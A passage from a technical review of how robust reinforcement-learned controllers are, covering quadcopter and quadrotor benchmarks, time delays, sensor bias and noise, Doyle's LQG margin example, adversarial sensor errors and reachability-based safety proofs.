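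Unlike Cortez and colleagues, Bernini and colleagues report how often their controllers met fixed requirements. They simulated a small quadcopter, the Crazyflie 2.0, whose controller has to follow target rates of roll, pitch and yaw. A test run lasted 20 seconds and could contain about 30 different targets. Whenever the target changed, one motor could lose up to 20% of its maximum power. In a separate test, gusts of wind reached 10 metres per second.

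The requirements are written in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for describing how signals change over time. A program can check whether a recorded run satisfies each requirement, and by what margin. After a target changes, the quadcopter must come within 5% of the new value in half a second. It may overshoot by at most 10% of the change during the first quarter of a second, and for the next quarter of a second it must stay within 5% of the change.

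Bernini and colleagues compared the network with two *PID controllers*, which compute the command from the error, its running total and its rate of change. One was the Crazyflie's standard controller, and the other was a faster one they designed. They changed neither the network's weights nor the PID gains for the tests with faults. The table gives the share of targets for which each controller met the requirement.

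| Controller and condition | Reaches target in time | Limited overshoot | Stays close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAC network, nominal | 97% | 97% | 99.5% |
| Best SAC network, weak motor | 94% | 93% | 82% |
| Best SAC network, wind | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Faster PID, nominal | 71% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Faster PID, weak motor | 58% | 94% | 3% |
| Faster PID, wind | 70% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Standard PID, nominal | 8% | 95% | 3% |
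| Standard PID, weak motor | 15% | 92% | 4% |
| Standard PID, wind | 7% | 94% | 3% |

The network met two of the three requirements far more often than either PID controller in every condition. Bernini and colleagues conclude that a weak motor degrades the network's performance very little, which is generous given that its failures in the last column rose from 0.5% to 18%. The failures could also be large. In a typical run with a weak motor, the worst deviation after the first quarter-second was 146% of the change in target for the network and 129% for the faster PID. Without the fault, the network's worst deviation was 2%.

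The standard PID controller reached its targets in time almost twice as often with a weak motor as with a healthy one. The quadcopter only has to come near the target once to meet the requirement, so if a fault makes it fly erratically, it may sometimes succeed by accident.

The effect of a 20% loss depends on how much power the quadcopter needs. The simulated model's constants imply that hovering takes about 72% of the maximum motor command. With the limit at 80%, the weak motor can still hold its share of the weight, and the fault matters only when a manoeuvre requires more than that. If the limit fell below 72%, no controller could keep the craft hovering level without letting it spin, so a test with such a fault would show only the limits of the motors.

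Bernini and colleagues also trained networks under motor faults and gave them the size of the power loss as an extra input. Under the same faults, the best of these met the three requirements for 91%, 90% and 79% of targets, slightly less often than the network trained without faults. They leave the explanation for future work.

### Comparing controllers with equal tuning

Even without any fault, the faster PID controller stayed close to its target only 0.5% of the time, so it was a weak baseline for that requirement. Bernini and colleagues designed it by hand, but they selected the best networks from thousands using the same requirements as in the test. The comparison therefore does not separate the robustness of each type of controller from the amount of tuning it received.

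Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, tried to separate these questions for quadrotors that follow a moving target. The conventional side was a *geometric controller*, a standard control law derived from the equations of motion, with eight numbers to tune. The learned side was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256 units. They surveyed earlier studies and found three advantages that learned controllers often had and conventional ones did not:

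- Training adjusts a network to maximise the score that the test will use, whereas an engineer often tunes the conventional controller by hand until it seems good enough.
- The network may practise on the same kind of path as in the test, while the conventional controller keeps settings that someone chose for hovering.
- The network may receive the upcoming points of the path. A geometric controller needs this information too, to work out how fast its target will accelerate and turn, but many comparisons leave it out.

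Kunapuli and colleagues used an optimiser to tune the geometric controller for the same reward and on the same paths as the network, and gave both controllers the next ten points on the path. On a quadrotor with a fixed arm, the network scored 13.6 out of 15 and the geometric controller 13.8. Without the upcoming points, the geometric controller scored 11.9, so a comparison that gave them only to the network would have made reinforcement learning look clearly better.

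On a plain quadrotor, the network scored 14.2 and the geometric controller 13.4. The network recovered faster from a bad start but kept a small permanent error, whereas the geometric controller's error shrank to zero. The choice of task therefore affects the ranking even after equal tuning. When the quadrotor with the arm had 0.8 seconds to catch a ball, the network caught it 65% of the time and the geometric controller 30%. With two seconds, both caught nearly every ball.

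Kunapuli and colleagues next took controllers tuned on the nominal model and tested them in non-nominal environments, again in simulation. They first drew the mass, inertia and thrust from a 20% range around their nominal values. The network's score fell by 0.9 points and the geometric controller's by 1.4, which they take as evidence that the network is more robust. But both position errors rose by only 0.005 metres, the network's from 0.119 to 0.124 and the geometric controller's from 0.158 to 0.163, so the two were equally robust on this measure.

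Kunapuli and colleagues also replaced the ideal motors with motors that have a response lag and limited power. The geometric controller still scored 12.7, but the network's score fell to 2.9, and its average position error grew to 0.86 metres. They suspect that the network had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which only ideal motors can follow. A network trained with the realistic motors from the start scored 13.1.

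## Latency

The motor lag that made Kunapuli and colleagues' network fail is only one source of delay. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, divide the time between a measurement and its effect into three parts: collecting and sending the measurement, computing a command, and sending and applying that command. Their effect on the control loop depends mostly on their sum.

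*Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays* (Sandha, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) reports camera and computing times measured on small hardware. The camera of a 1/18-scale car, set to 30 frames per second, delivered a new image every 20 to 45 milliseconds (ms). The car's neural network took 15 to 20 ms to compute a command on the graphics processor and up to 34 ms on the main processor. On a low-power microcontroller, going from two convolutional layers to four raised the computing time from 7.5 to 56 ms. A larger network may therefore do better than a smaller one in a simulator that ignores computing time, but worse on the robot.

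State estimation also adds delay. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) uses data from the real aircraft to estimate separate delays for the actuators, the joint sensors and the filter that computes velocity, and includes all three in training. For an ordinary quadrotor, *E2E-Fly* (2026) traces most of the delay to the motors and communication. Leaving the communication delay out of the simulator often caused rapid oscillation or even loss of control on the real aircraft.

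### A command for a state that has passed

Delay destabilises a loop because each command suits a state that the plant has already left. Take the clipped network u = −clip(2x, −1, 1) on the plant dx/dt = x + u, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and no command until the first measurement has gone round the loop. From x = 0.8, the state grows freely for 0.3 seconds and reaches

0.8 · e^0.3 ≈ 1.08

The command that then arrives is −1, the strongest the network can give. This is too weak for any x above 1, so the state grows without limit.

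Near zero, this loop has a delay margin of 0.60 seconds, twice the delay in the example. But the delay shrinks the region of attraction from between −1 and 1 to between −0.74 and 0.74. The unclipped rule u = −2x has the same delay margin and recovers from 0.8, because its first command is −1.6.

The outcome also depends on how a test begins. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues has separate tests for late measurements, late commands and irregular intervals between commands. In the late-command test, the first command acts at once and stays in force until the next one arrives. In the late-measurement test, the controller receives the starting state immediately. With either convention, the clipped network's command of −1 would act from the start, x would fall from 0.8 to 0.73 in the first 0.3 seconds, and the loop would recover. Both conventions are reasonable for testing a controller that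 is already running, but they would miss the failure of one switched on at x = 0.8.

### Adding the commands in transit

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and command determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy then needs only the current state, but with a delay, the latest measurement no longer provides enough information.

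Suppose the controller acts every tenth of a second, so that the next x is roughly 1.1x + 0.1u, and its measurements are three steps old. The latest measurement is 0.3. If the three commands since then were all zero, x is now 0.40. If they were all −0.6, x is now 0.20. The rule u = −2x gives −0.80 in the first case and −0.40 in the second, and no function of the measurement alone can produce both.

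When the delay is known, the remedy is to add the missing commands to the observation. For a delay of Δ steps, the policy receives

(s_(t−Δ), a_(t−Δ), …, a_(t−1))

which is the old state followed by every command whose effect the measurement does not yet show. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) sets out the decision process that has these lists as its states. It is again a Markov decision process, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. In the example, the list determines the current state exactly:

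x now = 1.331·(x measured) + 0.121u₁ + 0.11u₂ + 0.1u₃

where u₁ is the oldest of the three commands. The price is a longer input. If a command can take ten values, each extra step of delay multiplies the number of possible lists by ten. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, notes that this can slow learning, and describes methods that compress the history.

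Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and predict the missing state for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) trains a policy without delay and then deploys it with a Smith predictor, a classical device that uses a model of the plant to compensate for a delay. Errors in the model cause errors in the prediction. If the true plant is dx/dt = 1.2x + u and the model uses 1 instead of 1.2, a prediction over 0.3 seconds is 6% too low even with no commands in transit. According to the paper, existing robustness guarantees do not automatically cover a predictor with an arbitrary learned policy inside it.

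Neither method removes the delay. The start at x = 0.8 still fails because no command can act during the first 0.3 seconds. The controller also can't counter a sudden push on the plant for 0.3 seconds, and the effect of the push grows by 35% in that time. A perfectly predictable simulator has no such unexpected disturbances, so delay would in theory do no harm there. Wikman and colleagues therefore added 5% random noise to the commands of their simulated robots.

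### Random delay

In practice, delays vary from one command to the next. If only the measurements are late and each carries a timestamp from the sensor, the controller can still list the commands it has issued since the measurement was taken. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) defines a decision process of this kind. But when the controller chooses a command, it cannot know how long that command will be delayed after it is issued.

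A common solution is to hold every command until the longest possible delay has passed, which makes the delay constant. This is wasteful if long delays are rare. With a usual delay of 0.1 seconds and a worst case of 0.5, holding every command would shrink the clipped network's region of attraction from ±0.90 to ±0.61.

Sandha and colleagues instead measured the delay and gave it to the policy as an input. They trained two kinds of policy in simulation to drive their model car, drawing a new computing delay between 10 and 120 ms for each episode. Only one kind received the computing delay and the interval between images as inputs. They then tested both kinds on a real track, with the computing delay fixed at one of three values, and counted the completed laps out of 24 attempts.

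| Computing delay | Policy receives the delay | Policy does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 | 20 |
| 60 ms | 17 | 11 |
| 100 ms | 13 | 7 |

With 24 attempts, the difference at either of the longer delays could be chance. The combined result, 30 laps out of 48 against 18, is harder to attribute to chance, although the attempts came from only three trained networks of each kind. On the simulated track, the policies that received the delay also adapted to it, slowing from an average of 1.50 to 1.40 metres per second as it grew, while the others stayed at about 1.45. Training on varied delays can still be much better than training on none. Sandha and colleagues cite an earlier robot-arm experiment in which leaving random delays out of training cut the success rate on the real arm from 89% to 29%.

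ACDA, a method by Wikman and colleagues, does not require the delay to be known in advance. The policy sends a table of commands with one row for each possible delay, and a small program at the plant picks the row that matches the actual delay. Suppose the measurement is 0.3 and no earlier commands are on their way. For delays of one, two and three steps, a policy that follows u = −2x would put −0.66, −0.73 and −0.80 first in the three rows. The later entries in each row are spares in case the next table is late. ACDA works out which earlier commands will act before the new one by assuming that they had the same delay as the new one, which is a good guess if delays change slowly.

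Wikman and colleagues recorded delays on the WiFi of a university library and replayed them in simulations of five walking or running robots. The table gives the total reward per episode. SAC is a standard algorithm, and BPQL is designed for constant delays.

| Robot | SAC, latest measurement only | SAC, fixed worst-case delay and history | BPQL, fixed worst-case delay and history | ACDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
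| Ant | 168 | 681 | 2,423 | 4,381 |
| Humanoid | 955 | 595 | 939 | 5,606 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,325 | 232 | 3,209 | 8,369 |
| Hopper | 616 | 388 | 2,825 | 3,203 |
| Walker | 514 | 482 | 995 | 4,425 |

Adding the history to the input made SAC perform worse on four of the five robots. These runs also used the worst-case delay throughout, which may have caused some or all of the decline, but Wikman and colleagues say that policies that take the longer input are hard to learn directly.

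ACDA's lead is smaller than it appears in the table. The fixed-delay methods were set to assume a delay that seldom occurred. When Wikman and colleagues also tested these methods with shorter assumed delays, ACDA came first in 15 of 25 comparisons. Each score is the highest ten-run average reached at any point in training, which inflates every method's results.

A policy trained in simulation can cope with long random delays on real hardware if its role is limited. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), a robot arm follows an operator's movements under delays that vary between 90 and 290 ms. A separate estimator compensates for the delay, and the policy adds only a small correction to the torques of a conventional controller. The policy ran on the real arm without further training, though with larger errors than in simulation.

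### Measuring the delay margin

*Adaptive* flight controllers, which change their own gains in flight, for example after damage to a wing, pose a similar problem. They are nonlinear and vary with time, so the phase margin does not apply to them. *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control* (Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2009) proposes measuring a time-delay margin instead. The method adds a delay to the command in simulation and increases it until the response crosses a chosen limit, such as twice the response without the delay. This requires only a simulator, so it also works for a neural network.

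Like the linear delay margin, the measured margin is a number of seconds of extra delay at one point in the loop. Stepanyan and colleagues warn that it can be quite different if the delay is inserted elsewhere. Unlike the linear margin, it also depends on the starting state. For the clipped network, with no command before the first measurement arrives, the measured margin is 0.05 seconds from x = 0.95, 0.22 from x = 0.8 and 0.36 from x = 0.7. It approaches the calculated 0.60 only when the starting x is small. A short test might not reveal the instability, because small swings grow by only about 4% per second with a delay of 0.62 seconds.

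Simulations give only an upper bound on the time-delay margin, because they cover only the initial conditions that someone tried. In *Time Delay Margin Analysis for an Adaptive Controller*, Dorobantu, Seiler and Balas (2012) used a Lyapunov proof to add a lower bound for a simplified model of the X-15 research aircraft. They considered 140 ms a reasonable requirement, based on a 45° phase margin at 5.6 radians per second. With adaptation switched off, the loop is linear and its margin is 151 ms. With very slow adaptation, the true margin should be close to that, but they could prove only 110 ms. With faster adaptation, the simulations found failures at delays below 140 ms, which is enough to show that the controller misses the requirement. Although the closed loop had only four state variables, the better of their two proofs took about three hours for each delay they tried.

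A delay requirement can also make comparisons between controllers fairer. Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues, in *Implementation and Evaluation of Multiple Adaptive Control Technologies*, tuned seven adaptive controllers to tolerate a delay of 0.05 seconds before comparing them. This ruled out very high gains, which can make a controller perform unrealistically well in an ideal simulator. Training a nominal agent without latency does not rule out such gains.

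Tests at two delays can bracket the largest delay a controller tolerates. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) compares an unrestricted network with policies that can only switch between controllers covered by a common certificate. At a delay of 60 ms, the certified policies stayed safe in every run and the unrestricted network in 2% of runs. At 100 ms, no policy stayed safe. The certificate holds for the nominal model and covers neither delay, so it does not guarantee the safety observed at 60 ms.

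### Why retraining under latency can fail

Cortez and colleagues found that retraining with latency made their agent worse, while retraining with the other two kinds of error helped. They did not establish why.

Cortez and colleagues' agent may not have observed commands that had been sent but had not yet taken effect. This explanation is conjecture, because their paper does not list the network's inputs. Latency hides part of the loop's state, whereas a wrong constant changes how the plant responds but still lets the latest measurement describe the plant as it is now. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) reports that policies using only the last observation deteriorate quickly as delays grow. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained aircraft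 policies with delays of up to one 40 ms step and included the previous command in the observation, as a one-step delay requires. They did not compare these policies with ones trained without it. The results for SAC suggest that adding the command history might not have been enough for Cortez and colleagues' agent anyway.

Another possible explanation is that one policy had to control several different loops, because the latency changed from episode to episode. A gain that works well without delay may be too high with it, so a policy that cannot tell the episodes apart would have to be cautious in all of them. This would explain the poorer tracking on the reference model, but not the less steady command, since a cautious policy should give a smoother command.

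Varying delays may also disrupt learning. Sandha and colleagues argue that such delays add noise to the estimates of future reward that guide training. Their policies without the delay input earned less reward during training, which fits the argument but does not show that noise was the cause.

The clearest evidence points to chance, because the same training gave very different results from run to run. Retraining the controller several times at each latency limit, with past commands among the inputs in half of the runs, would test both this explanation and the one about missing commands.

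## Errors in sensors and state estimates

A controller can receive wrong measurements as well as late ones. Cortez and colleagues improved their agent by retraining it with estimation errors, but they used only one kind, in which the reported Mach number and altitude differed from the true values by a percentage that stayed fixed for the whole episode. Other kinds of error affect a control loop quite differently.

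### Noise, bias, scale errors and lag

Take the plant dx/dt = x + u again, with the command set to −2 times the sensor reading. A sensor with a constant *bias* b reads x + b, so the command is u = −2(x + b) and the loop becomes

dx/dt = −x − 2b

The loop is as stable as before, but the state settles at −2b, off target by twice the sensor's error. An integral term, as in a PID controller, would bring the reading to zero and leave x at −b.

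*White noise* takes a new, unrelated value at every measurement, so successive errors mostly cancel, as the random pushes on this plant did earlier. A *scale error* multiplies every reading by the same factor. On this plant, a sensor that reads 10% high has the same effect as a motor that is 10% too strong, so the gain margin covers it. With several state variables, a scale error in only one of them changes the gains relative to each other, which the margin for the whole loop does not cover.

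The remaining kind of error comes from an *estimator*, a program that computes the state from the measurements. A simple estimator smooths the readings by moving its estimate x̂ gradually towards them:

dx̂/dt = (x − x̂)/τ

This estimate is exact when x is constant, but it lags by about τ seconds when x changes. Because x̂ has its own dynamics, it adds a state variable to the closed loop, which can then become unstable even with a perfect sensor.

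| Error | Example | Effect on x | Unstable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | typically 0.1, new every 0.02 s | wanders by about 0.02 | never |
| Correlated noise | typically 0.1, persists for about 1 s | wanders by about 0.14 | never |
| Constant bias | always 0.1 too high | settles at −0.2 | never |
| Scale error | always 10% too high | returns to zero | the sensor shows half the true value or less |
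| Lagging estimator | smoothing with τ = 0.1 s | returns to zero | τ is 1 s or more |

Smoothing does not always reduce the effect of noise on the state. With τ = 0.5, white noise moves x about 40% further than it does without smoothing, because the feedback loop already averages the noise and the added lag makes the loop oscillate. Smoothing does make the command steadier here, which puts less strain on the motor.

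A controller can sometimes detect a sensor bias from its own commands. The one-line plant can rest only where x + u = 0, so a steady command of 0.2 means that x is −0.2, whatever the sensor reads. But a constant push on the plant would also require a steady command, so a controller that has to allow for both cannot tell a push from a sensor bias.

Real sensors often have the more harmful kinds of error. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) notes that in nuclear plants, radiation makes sensors drift, sensor noise is correlated over time, and some readings drop out.

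### An optimal design with no guaranteed margin

The linear quadratic regulator tolerates any gain factor above one half and 60° of phase, provided that it receives the true state. When the sensors measure only part of the state, an estimator has to supply the rest. For a linear plant with white noise, the optimal estimator is the *Kalman filter*. It runs a copy of the plant model and corrects it by the difference between the actual measurement y and the predicted one. On the one-line plant, it is

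dx̂/dt = x̂ + u + L(y − x̂)

The best value of L depends on how strong the disturbances are compared with the measurement noise, and it approaches 2 when the disturbances are very weak. *Linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control uses an optimal regulator that acts on a Kalman filter's estimate.

With L = 2 and u = −2x̂, the loop needs a gain factor above 0.75 to stay stable, compared with 0.5 for the regulator alone. The filter predicts the effect of each command using the nominal gain, so its prediction is wrong when the motor is weak. The filter is also designed for measurement errors that average to zero. Under a constant bias b, x settles at −4b, compared with −2b without the filter.

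This loop still has a usable margin. In Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, the plant has two state variables and the margin can all but disappear:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The sensor measures x₁ with noise, and a random disturbance w enters both equations. The cost adds up q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal regulator multiplies both estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates with the gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the strength of the disturbance relative to the measurement noise.

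Now let the true motor deliver m times the intended command, while the filter still assumes m = 1. From the closed loop's characteristic polynomial, Doyle obtained two conditions that m must satisfy for stability. Together they give

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

The product df appears because the filter's error about the motor is multiplied by both gains in the loop. Even when q and σ are close to zero, d and f are both 4, and m must lie between 0.875 and 1.0625. With d = f = 100, the upper limit is 1.0001. A designer who penalises errors heavily, or expects strong disturbances, therefore gets a controller that fails if the motor is even slightly too strong. Doyle remarked that engineers had often regarded both choices as ways to make a design less sensitive.

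The whole abstract of Doyle's "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators" is "There are none." LQG has no margins guaranteed for every plant. A particular LQG design may have good margins, and Doyle advised checking each one. He added that the margins can also vanish on plants that are stable without control.

### Doyle's example as a learning problem

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) applied a learning algorithm to this example. They used a version of the plant with a time step of 0.1 seconds, set q and σ to 1,000, and made the reward the negative of the LQG cost. The policy received only the noisy measurement of x₁. It had two internal memory variables and four adjustable parameters, enough to represent the optimal LQG controller exactly.

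The algorithm started from 30,000 random settings of the four numbers, took 100 gradient steps from each, and kept the best policy, whose cost was about 8% above the optimum.

| | Exact optimum | Policy found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Gain factors tolerated | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.07° | 0.33° |

A motor just over 1% too strong would destabilise the learned policy. The policy is fragile because the objective measures average performance on one model only. A neural network was not the cause, since the policy was linear. Nor was sampling error, since Venkataraman and Seiler computed the expected reward and its gradient exactly, by solving matrix equations instead of averaging simulated runs. The exact optimum is even more fragile than the policy that the search found, so in this case a better optimiser would have produced a more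 fragile policy.

The second example was a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion and a fast, lightly damped vibration. The optimal controller's disk margin allowed a gain increase of only 0.9%. The learned policies were too simple to reproduce this controller. Across 25 training runs, their costs ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072, while the allowed gain increase ranged from 1.3% to 31%. Policies with similar rewards can therefore differ greatly in robustness, and an engineer who looks only at the reward would miss this difference.

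#### Noise in training and errors in the model

Training with a stronger random disturbance w, though an obvious remedy, shrinks the margin further in Doyle's example, because a larger σ raises the filter gain d and so lowers the upper limit on m in the formula above. Seiler put the general point in a slide as "Process noise is not model uncertainty". An error in the motor's gain can make a linear loop unstable because it multiplies a signal inside the loop, whereas a disturbance of any strength cannot, because it pushes the plant from outside.

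The effect of extra noise depends on where it enters. If w entered only the second equation, alongside the command, designing the filter for a stronger w would gradually restore the regulator's own margins. This technique, called *loop transfer recovery*, requires knowing the plant's equations well enough to choose where to add the noise.

Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the command by a random factor during training. They drew the factor uniformly from 1 − b to 1 + b, with b between 0 and 0.4, and trained 20 times at each value of b. The margin grew with b, because a fragile policy becomes unstable for some of the factors and earns a very low reward. Performance fell as b grew, so b sets how much performance to give up for robustness. Lowering the reward's penalty on state errors also increased the margin in this example, and raising it reduced the margin, but they warn that such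 effects are hard to predict in more complicated problems.

LQG becomes fragile here because the controller must infer part of the state, as many neural policies must. A policy that receives a history of camera images or joint angles has to infer velocities and other hidden quantities. It therefore contains an estimator that nobody explicitly designed, with stability margins that remain uncomputed.

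### Errors that do the most harm

Tests with white noise measure the average effect of sensor error. Another approach assumes only a limit on the error and looks for the worst case within it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formulates this as a *state-adversarial* decision process. At each step, an opponent sees the true state s and shows the policy any ŝ from a set around s. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the plant's next state depends on s and that action. The usual model of imperfect sensors gives each state fixed observation probabilities, so it cannot represent an opponent that picks the worst observation.

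Sensor errors can do much more harm in the worst case than on average, as the clipped network u = −clip(2x, −1, 1) shows. Suppose the error can be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. If it takes a new random value every 0.02 seconds, x wanders around zero by about 0.08, and the controller would pass any test of reasonable length. If the sensor always reads 0.6 too low, x climbs from zero past 1 in 1.8 seconds and never comes back. If the error is instead limited to between −0.4 and 0.4, no sequence of errors can drive x from zero out of the recoverable range.

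The worst error in this example is constant. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) note that most research on robust reinforcement learning lets the error change freely from one step to the next. They also limit how much the error can change per step, usually to a fifth of the limit on its size. This limit only removes options, so it wouldn't help a perfect opponent choose more damaging errors, but it can help a trained opponent, which has fewer sequences to search and keeps pushing in one direction. On a simulated walking robot, a policy from an earlier robust training method stayed upright under freely changing errors but tended to fall to one side under slowly changing ones.

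Training with a random bias as well as noise may still leave out the dangerous cases. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. The controller can turn the front turbine slightly away from the wind so that its wake misses the one behind. One controller trained with white noise plus a bias that stayed constant through each episode, up to 10° in wind direction and 4 metres per second in wind speed. Quick and colleagues then trained an opponent that could vary the errors over time within the same limits on bias.

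Under the worst opponent, the controller trained on noise and bias produced 39% less power than the turbines would have made without steering. In the case examined closely, the opponent's false readings, including one of zero power from the rear turbine, led the controller to command turns so extreme that they would probably break a real machine. The best controller from an "arms race", in which controllers and opponents trained alternately against each other, still gained 7.9% under its worst opponent.

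The final comparison measured that gain against a fixed list of opponents, so it isn't guaranteed to hold against others. A new opponent trained against the winning controller might do more damage. During the arms race, the newest opponent usually beat the controller it had trained against. Quick and colleagues also report that results vary widely between training runs.

### Training on noise and meeting a bias

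*Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) describes a typical noise test of a policy that steers an electric vehicle and was trained with random observation noise of size 0.02. The policy's path error was 0.314 metres without noise and 0.308 metres with noise of 0.01. It rose sharply only when the noise exceeded 0.05, a level the paper describes as worse than typical sensor noise. The test used Gaussian noise without a bias. The effects of noise and bias are hard to compare in general, but on the one-line plant with a reading every 0.02 seconds, white noise of 0.05 moves the state about as far as a bias of 0.005.

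Training on noise might even teach a policy the wrong lesson about bias. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied simulated robot arms that learned from human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the problem concerns feedback in general. The arm had to pick up an object whose reported position was noisy during training. In a demonstration, the person steers the hand towards the object, so the hand's position also indicates where the object is. The network learned to combine the two sources, giving the noisy reading the weight

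α = V/(V + s²)

where s is the size of the noise and V is the squared error that the network attributes to its guess from the hand's position. Malili measured V at one noise level and correctly predicted α at others, with an average error of 0.025.

When the hand's position comes from a demonstration, a low α limits the effect of sensor errors. With α = 0.25, a reading that is 10 mm off shifts the estimated position by only 2.5 mm. This protection is lost in deployment, where the policy moves the hand itself. A constant offset in the reading draws the hand to one side, and the hand's position then agrees with the false reading. Until the hand touches something, the policy's inputs are exactly those it would receive if the object stood 10 mm further over.

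Malili tested this with constant offsets of 10 mm. In all 15 policies that were competent enough to judge, the hand followed the offset more closely than expected from α, and in eight it followed the offset fully. Noise in training also made some policies worse at the task. With perfect readings, policies that generate actions by diffusion succeeded at picking and placing a can 100% of the time when trained without noise, but only 88%, 65% and 22% of the time when trained with noise of 6, 12 and 24 mm. Training noise did help a simpler kind of network on another task, but only against fast noise like that used in training.

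### Proofs for every error within a limit

A proof can cover noise, bias and drift together if it assumes only that the error stays within a limit. The easiest guarantee to compute covers a single decision. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes one for policies that choose among a few possible commands. The network estimates the total future reward of each command. The method computes a lower bound on each estimate over all the states that could have produced the faulty reading, then picks the command with the highest bound. This reduced collisions in a simulated avoidance task. However, the bound applies only to the network's estimate of the reward, which may be wrong.

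A guarantee for a whole episode can come from adding noise on purpose. If the policy always adds Gaussian noise of size s to its observations, a small sensor error only shifts the noise slightly, and the policy sees nearly the same distribution of inputs as before. Suppose a policy with this added noise succeeds with probability p. Then errors of total size ε cannot push its success rate below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/s)

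where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A success rate of 98% can fall to 85% at worst when ε equals s.

The bound is weak against a constant bias because the total size ε is the square root of the sum of all squared errors in the episode. With s = 0.05, the 85% bound holds if only one reading is off, by 0.05. A constant bias over 400 steps reaches the same limit at 0.0025 per step.

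In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) computed bounds of this family for a lunar lander and a cart with a pole, using many simulated runs, with 99% statistical confidence. They found that policies trained to avoid bad outcomes as well as raise the average usually had better certified bounds, up to a point. A third example, a machine that wears out, suggests a reason. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so it is more likely to make the same decision when the reading is a little off. A policy that is too cautious repairs it so early that the cost outweighs the benefit.

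#### Working backwards from failure

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove safety for the closed loop itself. They assign each state a value V, which is the closest the system can come to failure under the worst errors, and compute it backwards from the end of the run. At the last moment, V is the state's distance from failure. One step earlier,

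V(x) = the smaller of x's distance from failure and the lowest V(next x) over all allowed errors e

where the next x results from the command the controller gives for x + e. A state with V above zero is safe. The calculation considers every allowed error afresh at each step, so the result holds for constant, drifting and random errors alike. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the continuous-time form of this calculation, which a computer solves on a grid of states.

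Lin and colleagues' first system is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second along a runway that extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing camera, and a formula with two gains turns the estimates into a rate of turn. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and set limits that contained a chosen share of those errors. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stay within limits that contain 99.68% of the observed errors. With limits that contain 99.7%, the proof fails for the original gains but succeeds for some others. Each calculation took at most two seconds.

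Even if 99.68% of images have errors within the bound, the probability that the aircraft is safe is not 99.68%, because the proof applies to a run only if every image is within the bound. If 0.32% of images have larger errors, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of 20 independent images does. The aircraft may well stay on the runway even then, since one bad image seldom does much harm. Glare that spoils many images in a row would be more serious.

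The second system is a lunar rover that drives among obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues verified a conventional planner and a neural network trained to imitate it. They used α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the network could give at each grid point, which took about 30 minutes and made the result somewhat conservative. They could find the worst error exactly for the planner.

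They also checked the planner by random testing, with 10,000 simulated runs from each grid point and errors drawn evenly within the limits. The tests missed many unsafe states for which the proof method could produce actual sequences of errors leading to a collision. Random draws hardly ever produce the sustained errors that cause the collisions, so the testing was insufficient even though its results settled within the first tenth of the runs.

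On a simpler version with one obstacle, the volume marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large with an older tool that follows sets of states as with the grid method. The grid method's drawback is the number of points it needs. The rover required 100 million for three state variables and time, and each further state variable would multiply that by about a hundred. The method also treats the estimator's output as the true state plus a bounded error. A filter with its own dynamics fits this model only if the bounds are wide enough to contain every error it makes in the loop.

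#### Proofs with a camera in the loop

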